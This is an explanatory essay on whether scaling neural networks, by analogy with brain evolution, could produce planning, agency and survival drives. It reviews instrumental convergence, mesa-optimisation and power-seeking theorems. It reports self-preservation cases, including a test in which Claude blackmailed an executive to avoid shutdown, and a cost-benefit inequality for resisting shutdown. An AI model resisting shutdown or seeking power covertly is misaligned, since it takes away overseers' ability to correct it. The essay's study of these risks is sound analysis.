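# Scaling neural networks and the evolution of brains: could greater complexity yield agency, planning and survival drives?

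## What is being compared, and the claims drawn from it

Artificial neural networks are computer programs inspired by nervous systems. The largest include the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These have become far more capable over the past decade, in large part because developers made them bigger and trained them on more text with more computing power. Some researchers see a precedent in the evolution of brains. The first nervous systems were small and simple. Over hundreds of millions of years some became large, and animals with large brains plan, pursue goals and fight to stay alive. These researchers reason that if an increase in size produced those traits in animals, it might also produce them in machines. The comparison is speculative, and it groups together traits that may have different origins.

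### Artificial networks

The basic unit dates from 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a nerve cell as a switch that follows a simple rule. Solé and Seoane (2022), in *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, write the rule in this way:

Sᵢ(t + 1) = σ( Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Sⱼ(t) − θᵢ )

Here Sⱼ is the state of a unit that sends a signal (1 if it fires, 0 if it does not), wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit i, and θᵢ is unit i's threshold. The function σ equals 1 when the quantity in brackets is positive and 0 otherwise, so unit i fires only when the weighted signals reaching it add up to more than its threshold. Positive weights excite the unit and negative ones inhibit it. McCulloch and Pitts showed that any logic circuit can be built from such units. Today's networks use smoother functions than an on-off step and stack their units in many layers, but what they learn is still stored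 in adjustable numbers called parameters, most of which are weights.

A language model is a large neural network that learns to predict text. In pretraining, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that came next in the passage more probable. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, partly through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. A language model agent is a model that has been given tools, such as a web browser, and a task that takes many steps.

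Scaling means making a network larger and training it on more data with more computation, while keeping its basic design much the same. Developers pursue it because the improvement is regular. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text, falls as a power law of model size and dataset size, so each tenfold increase lowers it by roughly the same proportion. *From Text to Life* (2024) recounts that this discovery led researchers to build models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

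Particular abilities appear less regularly as models grow. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) describes some as appearing abruptly once a model passes a certain size, and researchers call these abilities emergent. A jump in test scores does not establish what happened inside the network, and *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) lists further evidence that could support the label, such as new internal abstractions that make a model demonstrably more efficient at solving problems. Being able to do something when asked also differs from having a drive, which would be a tendency to do it whether or not anyone asks. Falling perplexity does not measure that tendency.

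### Neurons and early nervous systems

A neuron is a cell with long branches that passes signals to other cells at junctions called synapses. According to the review *Gap junctions*, the sending cell at a chemical synapse stores a neurotransmitter in tiny sacs and releases it across a space of 20 to 30 nanometres to receptors on the target cell. At an electrical synapse, or gap junction, channels join the two cells directly and let ions and small molecules through.

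Solé and Seoane trace the early history from single neurons to connected groups. A crucial step was the interneuron, a cell that sits between sensing and acting cells and allows more than a fixed response to each stimulus. Brains then arose in bilateral animals, those with a left and a right side, which moved among predators and prey. One hypothesis is that movement drove the change, because an animal that explores its surroundings benefits from predicting them. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, date the first brains to around half a billion years ago and say rudimentary nervous systems are older.

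### Sizes

The table compares five animals with Qwen-3 (14B), a language model released by the Chinese company Alibaba. Its published parameter count is 14 billion. Dashes mark counts not needed for the comparison.

| System | Neurons | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | 6,393 chemical synapses and 890 gap junctions |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 | 54.5 million synapses between these neurons; about 130 million in the whole brain |
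| Honeybee (worker) | 810,000 to 960,000 | – |
| Mouse | – | about 89 billion synapses in the neocortex alone |
| Human | about 86 billion (estimates run from 61 to 99 billion) | about 60 trillion in the cortex |
| Qwen-3 (14B) | – | 14 billion parameters |

Some of these figures are more certain than others. Biologists have traced the worm's entire nervous system, and *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* gives the totals above. Dorkenwald and colleagues reconstructed the brain of one adult fly from electron microscope images. Raji and Potter (2021) counted cells instead of tracing them and found 199,380 neurons, as reported in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*. *Arthropod spatial cognition* gives the lower figure for the honeybee, and *The Bee as a Model to Investigate Brain and Behavioural Asymmetries* gives the higher one.

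*A null model of the mouse whole-neocortex micro-connectome* calculates the mouse figure by multiplying a measured density, 0.72 synapses per cubic micrometre, by the volume of the neocortex, the outer sheet of the mammalian brain. Applying that density to the whole brain would be misleading, because Santuy, Tomás-Roca and colleagues (2020) found in *Estimation of the number of synapses in the hippocampus and brain-wide* that densities vary widely between regions.

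The usual figure of 86 billion neurons for humans comes from the brains of four men. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that four brains can only narrow the average to between 73 and 99 billion, and that the one other study he found, of five women, points to 61 to 73 billion. The human synapse total is the least reliable number in the table. It appears as background in *Fuzzy logic systems and medical applications* and is accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

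These uncertainties are small compared with the differences between parameter and synapse counts. Qwen-3 (14B) has more than a hundred parameters for every synapse in the fly's brain. A honeybee's brain occupies about one cubic millimetre, so at the fly's density of 7.4 synapses per cubic micrometre it would hold about 7 billion synapses, half the model's parameter count. Models with hundreds of billions of parameters also have more parameters than the mouse's neocortex has synapses. Of the animals in the table, only humans clearly have more synapses than these models have parameters.

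If large language models resemble early nervous systems, the resemblance must be in organisation, since the models are already large, and they would still lack something that animals have. The two also developed in a different order. Brains controlled moving bodies long before they produced abstract thought, whereas developers trained language models on an enormous amount of text before giving them tools to act with.

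Brain size is a poor guide to behaviour. The smallest insects have brains of about 10,000 cells or fewer, yet *Arthropod spatial cognition* describes them as having a full set of behaviours, including flight, mating and the search for hosts. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human average. But 251 billion of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, where the extra neurons may reflect specialised control of sensation and movement.

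### Why a parameter is not a synapse

In the formula above, one weight represents the entire influence of one unit on another, whereas real neurons are often connected by several synapses. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* counts about 2.7 million connections between pairs of neurons in the fly, after excluding the weakest. In the worm reconstruction used in *Synaptic polarity and sign-balance prediction using gene expression data*, 20,589 chemical synapses make up 3,638 connections (this reconstruction also has about three times as many synapses as the one in the table). If a parameter corresponds to a connection rather than a synapse, the fly's total is twenty times smaller, and the ratio of the model's parameters to that total is twenty times larger.

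Other differences point the other way. A synapse does more than multiply a signal by a number. It has its own transmitter and receptors, and a gap junction can carry signals in both directions. Worm neurons also communicate through monoamines, a family of chemicals that includes dopamine and serotonin. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* maps these signals as a separate network because a map of the synapses does not show them. Solé and Seoane add that a single neuron may compute more than the threshold rule allows. A language model, meanwhile, applies the same parameters to every token it reads, so one parameter takes part in many operations that might need separate connections in a brain. None of these differences provides a way to convert a number of synapses into a number of parameters.

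Even with a perfect count, we would not know what each neuron does. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* for decades, but Emmons (2024) reports in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* that the functions of many of its 302 neurons are still unknown.

### The argument from growth

*When Brain-inspired AI Meets AGI* (2023) compares the improvement from the language model GPT-2 to the larger GPT-3 with the link between larger brains and more complex cognition in animals. The essay *scaling hypothesis* describes a more radical theory, that intelligence is just simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a large enough scale. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made a similar argument from a graph of brain sizes. Solé and Seoane are not convinced by the repeated claims that larger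 systems will eventually match human cognition or become conscious. They point out that artificial systems are often brittle outside well-controlled settings, though they were writing before the current generation of models.

These statements mostly concern intelligence. To reach goals and drives as well, the argument has to run roughly as follows:

1. Brains and artificial networks are alike in the respect that matters, since both consist of many simple units whose connections change with experience.
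2. As brains grew in the course of evolution, planning, agency and survival drives appeared.
3. The growth of brains brought these traits about.
4. Artificial networks are now growing in a comparable way.
5. Therefore planning, agency and survival drives will appear in artificial networks as they grow.

The argument depends mainly on the premise that brain growth caused the new traits. Larger brains and new traits could have developed together because natural selection favoured both, and a trait that animals already had when their brains were tiny cannot have been caused by later growth. The conclusion also combines three separate claims, that scale yields planning, agency and survival drives, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, a chess program plans without having any stake in its own continuation, and a roundworm keeps itself alive although, as far as anyone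 knows, it plans nothing.

### Planning, agency and survival drives

Planning is choosing an action by first representing its consequences. A reflex does not qualify, however well evolution has fitted it to what usually happens next. In a language model, the actions can be as small as words. For example, a model might write "an" because it has already selected a noun that begins with a vowel. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) counts this as planning if the model's internal features represent the coming word and influence both that word and the text leading up to it. By this test, planning improved with size in the Qwen-3 family, which supports the claim that greater complexity could yield planning, although planning several tokens ahead was still rare at 14 billion parameters.

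Mumford (2026), in *AIs and Humans with Agency*, notes that five-year-olds cannot yet build a plan out of smaller plans or make backup plans. Adult planning develops fully only in adolescence. He attributes the change to learning from experience and mistakes, and to growing connections with the frontal lobe as myelin, an insulating sheath, forms around long nerve fibres. If he is right, size is at most one of the factors in planning ability.

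Agency is the capacity to act towards goals across changing circumstances. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* uses a similar definition, the ability to pursue goals autonomously over extended periods, and finds purposeful behaviour even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and steers by chemical gradients. If so few neurons suffice for agency in its simplest form, then agency did not require large brains, which is a problem for the argument from growth. A defender can reply that growth allowed animals to pursue goals for longer and more flexibly, but this is a claim about degree and needs evidence that agency increased as brains grew.

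Some authors define agency more strictly. *Evolution of Brains and Computers* adopts a definition of autonomy on which a system must build and maintain the rules that define it. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster, whose work is recounted in *Plural Embodiment(s) of Mind*, even defined computation as anything a living system does to preserve itself. On definitions this strict, any agent would try to survive, because a system that did not maintain itself would not count as an agent. The looser definition keeps the claims about agency and survival separate, so that evidence can count for or against each.

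A survival drive is a tendency to keep oneself going regardless of the situation or task. Derived self-preservation is narrower, because a system avoids shutdown only when staying in operation helps it reach some other goal. A program told to finish an inventory by Friday might resist being switched off on Wednesday but not on Saturday, when the work is done. Mumford recounts a test with the same structure by the AI company Anthropic. Its model Claude, which had the goal of serving a company's interests, learned that an executive intended to switch it off and blackmailed him, reasoning that the company needed its protection. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, is also referring to derived self-preservation when he warns that AI systems will try to survive.

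The difference matters for prediction, though it may seem academic to someone trying to switch a system off. Derived self-preservation requires only a goal and enough planning ability to predict that shutdown would frustrate it, so it could plausibly grow with capability, and it should vanish when the goal does. A survival drive needs its own source, which in animals seems to be older than reasoning. *Dialog between artificial intelligence & natural intelligence* stages a debate in which the artificial side expects unlimited computing power and data to deliver even free will. The natural side replies that basic survival cannot depend on reasoning. An animal would starve or be eaten long before it could work out why it should live. The natural side adds that the prefrontal cortex, the region key to reasoning, is the last part of the human brain to mature.

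### What the analogy needs

An argument from analogy infers a further similarity between two things from known ones. The inference is good only if the same mechanism links the further similarity to the known ones in both cases. Solé and Seoane give the example of the camera eye, which several animal groups evolved independently. To explain such convergence, they look for a shared external pressure or a mathematical constraint that leaves few workable designs.

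They also find convergence between brains and machines. Networks trained to recognise objects contain units whose activity correlates with that of neurons in the human visual system, and the early stages of both detect edges. This is plausibly because edges are the simplest salient features of natural images, so anything that learns to see will tend to find them. The analogy is good because brains and networks share an input and a task, and it doesn't depend on the size of the network.

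In *Are brains and AI converging?*, Sejnowski proposes a broader mechanism. Brains and language models may both build internal models of the world by making many small predictions and learning from the errors. He also points out that the basal ganglia, deep structures that help to select actions, use the same algorithm to learn sequences that lead to reward as AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. If so, there is some reason to expect artificial networks to plan and pursue goals when their training rewards doing so, but the mechanism gives no reason for them to value their own survival.

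Artificial networks and animals can easily behave alike without sharing a mechanism, and the resemblance is most likely to mislead when the behaviour concerns survival. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports on agents in a simulated world with sources of energy. Every model in the study behaved in ways that looked biological, although nobody had told it to survive. The study's explanation is that the models absorbed the reasoning about survival that fills human writing. If that is right, a larger network would at most reproduce the behaviour more faithfully. Animals acquired their drives through selection, because those that failed to keep themselves alive left fewer descendants. The claim about survival drives therefore follows from the history of brains only if something in the training of artificial networks has the effect that selection had on animals.

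## Whether training resembles evolution or learning in one lifetime

An animal's behaviour is shaped by natural selection, which acted on its genome over millions of years, and by what its brain learns from experience over a few weeks or decades. A language model's development doesn't divide in the same way, so what the analogy with brains predicts depends on which part of that development is compared with evolution.

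### Candidates for the part of evolution

The linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026), in *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, propose that pretraining is a very fast form of evolution. In their analogy, the possible settings of a network's parameters are the variety in a population, each small adjustment is a mutation, and human writing is the environment. The selection pressure is prediction error, so a model "survives" by predicting text well. They compare post-training on human ratings to sexual selection. They also suggest that the amount of text is closer to evolutionary experience than to individual learning, since a person would need about 2,855 years of continuous reading to get through GPT-3's training text. However, that is little more than a hundred human generations, which is a short time for evolution.

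Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro define evolution as requiring blind variation in a population over many generations, which counts against the comparison. Pretraining normally produces one network, and the changes to it are not blind, because gradient descent calculates which way to move each parameter. No variant dies or leaves offspring. They acknowledge that they are using survival and death as metaphors here, but an argument about survival drives needs literal survival and death.

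Pretraining is mechanically closer to learning in one animal's lifetime than to evolution, because a single network changes its connections in response to experience. The AI researcher Quintin Pope takes this view in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most tasks). But unlike language models, animals don't start as random networks. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and a spider is born ready to hunt. Much of what they can do must therefore come from the genome. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Zador (2019) compares training to both evolution and learning, since an artificial network has to extract from its data the equivalent of both what an animal inherits through its genome and what it learns after birth. He suggests that "supervised evolution"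 would be about as accurate a name for training on labelled examples as "supervised learning".

Developers' work could also be compared to evolution. They try out designs, datasets and reward schemes, keep what works and build the next model on it, much as a breeder chooses which dogs to mate. This resembles natural selection more than gradient descent does, because unsuccessful variants disappear. But developers test far fewer variants than natural selection, which by Zador's account worked on quadrillions of individuals. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, doubts that OpenAI used as much computing to tune GPT-4's design as it did for the single final training run. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly broaden and its safety training fails to keep up.) Unlike natural selection, developers can also look ahead when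 they choose.

### The genomic bottleneck

Whatever evolution taught animals had to pass from parent to offspring through the genome, and the genome is small. Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck. DNA has four bases, so each base pair can store 2 bits, and a human genome of about 3 billion base pairs holds at most about 6 billion bits, less than a gigabyte. To list the brain's wiring, one would have to record which neuron each synapse leads to. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes log₂(8.6 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 36 bits. For 10¹⁴ synapses, Zador's round number for the whole brain, the list would take

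10¹⁴ × 36 = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits,

which is 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Using the lower count of 60 trillion synapses in the cortex would still leave a factor of 360,000, and neither figure includes the strength of each synapse.

Evolution could in principle specify a roundworm's nervous system connection by connection. According to *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), the worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits, while a full table of which of its 302 neurons connect to which needs only about 90,000. In a mammal, evolution can specify only rules for growing a brain, such as which types of cell should connect, and it can reuse those rules many times.

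Such rules can still produce specific behaviour. Zador describes deer mice that dig burrows typical of their own species even when raised by another species. Rats avoid the smell of fox urine, and mice react defensively to looming shapes, without learning either response. A fruit-eating animal might likewise inherit a tendency to look for trees and then learn where the local ones are. So the genome has room to encode what an animal should seek and avoid, including the innate drives of the brainstem, and the animal can learn the rest.

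Selection favours inborn responses because mistakes early in life can be fatal. Shuvaev and colleagues express this in a simple model, in which p(t) is the probability that an animal is still alive at time t:

p(t + 1) = p(t) [1 − α(1 − c(t))]

Here c(t) is the share of situations the animal handles correctly, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how dangerous errors are. If α is 0.1, an animal that responds correctly 98 per cent of the time has a 96 per cent chance of surviving 20 steps, while one that responds correctly half the time has a 36 per cent chance. Within several dozen generations of their simulation, individuals with high innate performance replaced those that had to learn everything. In pretraining, by contrast, a language model makes terrible predictions at first, and the only consequence is that the algorithm adjusts its parameters.

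Shuvaev and colleagues also built an artificial bottleneck. They trained a network of about 600,000 parameters to read handwritten digits, and a much smaller network, the "genome", to generate the larger one's connection strengths. By alternating the two kinds of training, they found wiring that was both effective and easy to compress. A genome of about 2,000 parameters produced a network that read 94 per cent of unfamiliar digits correctly before any training of its own, compared with 98 per cent for a fully trained network.

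Compression also affected what the networks learned to do. In one simulation, a cheetah earned reward for moving forward. Ordinary networks often made it tumble on its head or glide along on its back, while networks grown from a genome about a fifth of their size made it run conventionally. The compressed networks also adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half. This suggests that compression favours general solutions, though not reliably, since a genome trained on digits didn't help with pictures of clothing. The setup also differs considerably from biology, because gradient descent took the place of evolution and what each generation learned fed back into its genome, which doesn't happen in animals.

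A trained language model doesn't pass through such a bottleneck, because developers copy every parameter. Stored at 16 bits each, the 14 billion parameters of Qwen-3 (14B) take up about 220 billion bits, nearly 40 times what a human genome can hold. Evolution had to give animals general instructions, which may partly explain why drives such as hunger and fear apply across so many situations. A model has room for many specific habits, including reactions to shutdown that depend on how a request is worded. This makes patchy self-protective behaviour more likely than a single standing drive, although a model has room for such a drive too.

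### Goals that nobody specified

Even if training doesn't instil a survival drive directly, it might produce a system with goals of its own. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* rejects the comparison with evolution but explains its appeal. When a program learns to play Pac-Man by reinforcement learning, an outer algorithm edits the inner one that plays the game. Natural selection likewise edits the brain's algorithm through the genome.

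Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, analyse what happens if the inner algorithm is itself an optimiser, meaning a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. A program that compares plans in this way is an optimiser, but a bottle cap is not, even though it keeps water in the bottle very well, because its designer did the searching. If training produces such a program, there are two optimisers, the training algorithm and the trained network, and their objectives can differ. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below".

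They illustrate the difference with a maze. Developers reward an agent for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward. The developers discover which one they have only when they put it in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

Their biological example is the human decision not to have children. Evolution selected organisms, roughly, for spreading their genes, but people don't generally value how common their genes are in the population. They pursue other things that used to go together with having descendants. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point with contraception, in a passage quoted in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. He says human behaviour still served genetic fitness after the introduction of farming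 and stopped doing so later, during a fast burst of new technology. Hubinger and colleagues are more cautious. They call evolution "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they don't expect the analogy to withstand intense scrutiny.

Pope thinks the analogy between training and evolution fails completely. Evolution adjusted only genomes, which set up the brain's learning process and reward circuitry, and people's values then came from what they experienced. He estimates that at two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Evolution cannot correct the learning if it goes wrong during those years. Developers, by contrast, directly change the network that will later act, and they can correct it during training.

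He also rejects the idea that humans were trained in the ancestral environment and then released into the modern one. Each person's brain learns anew from the surroundings it grows up in, so he counts ancient and modern humans as separate training runs. Differences in their behavior are therefore not evidence of how one trained network will behave when its surroundings change.

Some critics dispute the example on other grounds. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence was an enormous success in evolutionary terms, and that we find no ruins left by species that became too intelligent to reproduce. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* concludes that, if the analogy holds, AI systems should be more likely to do what training selected them for. But a good record doesn't show which goal produced it, since the agent that seeks red things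 also has a perfect record as long as every door is red.

Pope holds that if we understand why something happened in evolution, and the same mechanism is absent from AI, then evolution provides no evidence about whether it will happen in AI. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. That is a fair objection to how far Pope takes his point, but it doesn't make the analogy between evolution and training sound, because he has identified a real difference in mechanism.

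The other answer is that training does resemble learning in one lifetime, but the same problem arises there. Commenters made this argument under Pope's longer post, *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Pope had explained that people learn to want ice cream because eating it activates their reward circuits, and concluded that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. One commenter replied that training examples cannot separate two goals that fit them equally well. Another pointed out that actions may later become available that never came up in training, as eating ice cream did for humans. A third argued that human values have already diverged from the brain's reward system in billions of lifetimes.

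I find this answer more persuasive because it does not depend on evolution at all.

The maze example applies to any learner whose training doesn't distinguish between two goals. It shows that unintended goals can arise, but finding out how often they do requires experiments.

Kulveit and rosehadshar (2023), in *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment*, draw on evolution without assuming that training resembles it. When separate lineages evolve the same trait, as sharks and dolphins did with their body shape, the cause may be a pressure general enough to affect AI systems too. They note that agency appears in many animals, but that predicting what most animals will do requires knowing their instincts and habits as well as their goals. They guess that pursuing goals more consistently takes extra information processing, which often isn't worthwhile.

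They also warn against mistaking a common trait for a convergent one. Many animals have hooves because they inherited them from a shared ancestor, so hooves are weak evidence of a general selection pressure. Likewise, if animals inherited the basis of their survival drives from a common ancestor, the presence of these drives in millions of species is closer to one piece of evidence than to millions.

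### What each mapping predicts about drives

If pretraining is the counterpart of evolution, it selects for accurate prediction. A survival drive gains no direct advantage from this, because a tendency to avoid shutdown doesn't help a model predict the next word. Larger models should only become better at portraying the survival drive that human writing describes. However, a model that became a mesa-optimiser (a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal) could still try to preserve itself as a means to its goal.

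If training is more like learning in one lifetime, the source of reward matters most. An infant animal's innate drives determine what it finds rewarding, whereas a network has no inherited drives and its developers decide what earns reward. An agent rewarded only for finishing tasks could learn to avoid interruption if it is sometimes interrupted in training and can affect whether that happens. In that case, two models of the same size could respond very differently to shutdown, and changing the rewards should change the response.

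If developers play the part of evolution, models should acquire the traits that developers and customers want. Open resistance to shutdown would usually count against a model, but unnoticed resistance could persist. A survival drive could build up over generations only if it helped models get chosen and passed to their successors. Pope notes that developers train each new model from scratch, which limits inheritance, but they also train some models on text from earlier ones. He considers this riskier than other ways of improving AI because the feedback could move models away from human values. The process would be much closer to natural selection if AI systems copied themselves, because their behaviour would then affect how many copies they left.

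## Theoretical arguments on whether a capable system would want to survive

Geoffrey Hinton thinks a capable system would come to seek its own survival without being told to. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, he argues that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals "will realize that it needs to survive" to achieve the goals people gave it. It would adopt this goal through reasoning, unlike an agent trained in a maze, which may come to seek red things by accident. Hinton also cites experiments in which chatbots appeared to resist replacement, but his argument does not depend on them.

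### Survival as a subgoal

The philosopher Gallow recounts in *Instrumental Divergence* that Omohundro reached much the same conclusion in 2008. Even without knowing an advanced AI's ultimate goals, Omohundro expected it to want to survive, keep its desires unchanged, improve itself and acquire resources.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, set out two theses that support this prediction. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will still pursue some of the same means, because those means help with almost any goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes a shorter version from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

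Survival would help an agent fetch coffee, but it is less clear what the agent would do to survive. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that certain means would help agents with many different goals from the claim that agents will pursue those means. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Gallow similarly notes that becoming a billionaire would be useful to him but not worth the time.

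A simple inequality shows what Hinton's argument needs. Suppose people are about to switch an agent off and it has some way to resist. Resisting serves its goals only if

r(q₁ − q₀)V > C

Here q₁ is the chance of success if the agent stays on, q₀ is the chance that the goal is achieved anyway if the agent is switched off, and r is the chance that resistance works. V is the value the agent places on the goal, and C is the value of what it gives up by resisting. Suppose the agent has a 90 per cent chance of success, its replacement has an 80 per cent chance, and resistance works half the time. The agent then gains only 5 per cent of V by resisting, so even a modest loss should deter it.

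Hinton's argument is strongest when q₀ is close to zero, but q₀ is not always that low. Gallow notes in an online discussion of his paper that an agent's goal can be achieved after the agent is gone. Greater capability would probably raise q₁ and r, and would help the agent notice the opportunity. It has no obvious effect on C, which depends on what else the agent values. Some people have suggested to Gallow that the costs of acquiring resources and technology would be low for a superintelligence. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the costs low is already making an assumption about the superintelligence's desires.

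Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against Hinton by telling Quanta Magazine that a person who goes to fetch a cup of coffee does not try to accumulate all the world's resources or do everything possible to avoid interruption. Her example is a good reply to the idea that a rational agent pursues one goal above all else, but a weaker one to the idea that an agent would take simple precautions, since people fetching coffee do look before crossing the road. They would look without the errand too, because they already have a survival drive, so humans are a poor test of whether an errand alone could produce self-preservation.

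Mitchell also observes that nobody expects Sora, a program that generates videos, to worry about being shut down. She thinks we suspect chatbots of worrying about it because they use language so well. But Sora doesn't carry out long tasks by setting itself subgoals, so Hinton's argument wouldn't apply to it anyway.

Zador, the neuroscientist behind the genomic bottleneck, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun dispute the link between intelligence and a survival drive more directly. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), they define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, which means it doesn't supply the goal itself. They argue that natural selection gave animals their survival instincts, and that AI systems never went through it. They also write that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate any more than horns do.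 Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, but they live largely solitary lives and the females do not seek dominance.

Zador and LeCun's separation of intelligence from goals is a strong objection to the argument from growth. If intelligence is only a means, a larger network may get better at reaching goals without acquiring the goal of staying alive. But the objection doesn't answer Hinton, who assumes that people supply the goal. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals, yet he expects systems to preserve themselves as a means to their goals. The disagreement is therefore about what follows once a system has a goal.

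### Counting the outcomes

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle part of this disagreement mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They cite Zador and LeCun, as well as Mitchell, as suspecting that people project human instincts onto machines. Their theorems are meant to show that a tendency to avoid shutdown can arise without any such instinct, because of the number of options that shutdown removes.

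A small case contains the main idea. An agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then choose among three others. Draw a reward for each of the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution, and ignore any reward collected along the way. Each outcome then has the same chance of being the best, so

P(staying on is optimal) = 3/4.

If staying on led to 99 outcomes instead of three, the probability that the agent would stay on would be 99/100. The agent stays on because the outcome it ranks highest is usually one it can reach only by staying on, not because it values being on for its own sake.

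Turner and colleagues prove a more general result that does not require independent draws. They use a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and receives a reward in each state. Shutdown is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. They take any set of rewards and consider every way of reassigning them to the states, so they don't have to assume how likely different rewards are. In the small case, the rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0 can go to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Six of these give shutdown the highest reward, and 18 give it to one of the other outcomes. Turner and colleagues are counting reassignments of this kind when they write that "most" reward functions favour an action.

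They also define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state s, it is

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

where R(s) is the reward for being in the state, V*(s) is the total reward the agent would get from there by acting optimally, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward that the agent already has and cannot influence. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, a terminal state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state in which the agent can remain, or from which it can move to one other state and remain there, has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. In this sense an agent that survives has more power than one that doesn't.

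The video game Pac-Man is a larger example. When a ghost catches the player, the game ends on a final screen that never changes. A player who stays alive can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Turner and colleagues prove that, for most reward functions, an agent trying to maximize its long-run average reward should avoid dying immediately, although most of those reward functions don't resemble the game's own score.

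The tendency to prefer staying on depends on planning. Suppose the agent in the small case must pass through one intermediate state before it chooses among the three outcomes. If it considers only its next reward, it compares that state with shutdown, and its chance of preferring to stay on falls from 3/4 to 1/2. A system that looks further ahead and can reach more outcomes should therefore have a stronger tendency to stay on. This is the best theoretical reason to expect self-preservation to increase with capability.

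The theorems cover only agents that act optimally in a finite world that they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely but have not proved it. The argument also treats shutdown as a terminal state, which fits a destroyed robot better than a language model. If someone can restart the model later, shutdown is more like a pause, and many of the other outcomes remain available.

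### How training changes the odds

Thorstad objects that developers do not assign rewards at random, using the example of an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other outcome at 2 or less. Most rearrangements of those values would make the agent avoid shutdown, but it acts on the values it has. The rearrangements count as evidence only if we think the agent could easily have ended up with one of them.

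Thorstad compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it is not just luck that he values helping her more. If blackmail and murder are added as options, most ways of rearranging his values among the options favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. How likely he is to do so depends on how he acquired his values, and the theorems do not model learning.

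In the small case, if training makes a system prefer to accept shutdown 95 times out of 100 and leaves its preferences random in the other five, the probability that it prefers to stay on falls from 3/4 to 0.05 × 3/4, or less than 4 per cent.

But training can also make an agent more likely to avoid shutdown. An agent rewarded only for finishing tasks earns nothing if it is shut down early, so it has more reason to stay on than most agents with random rewards. The fact that rewards aren't random therefore does not show that trained systems will accept shutdown. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to choose good rewards, but add that this may be hard.

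Thorstad accepts that simple agents pick up the wrong goals, as one did when it learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they opened, but he expects this to become rarer as systems learn from a wider range of situations. In his own test, the language model GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours as a way of curing cancer faster. This shows that the model can recognise an appalling plan in conversation, but it is weaker evidence about what the model would do over a long task. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that if developers penalise power-seeking whenever they see it, a system might learn to seek power discreetly, because gaining power often helps to produce results that earn reward.

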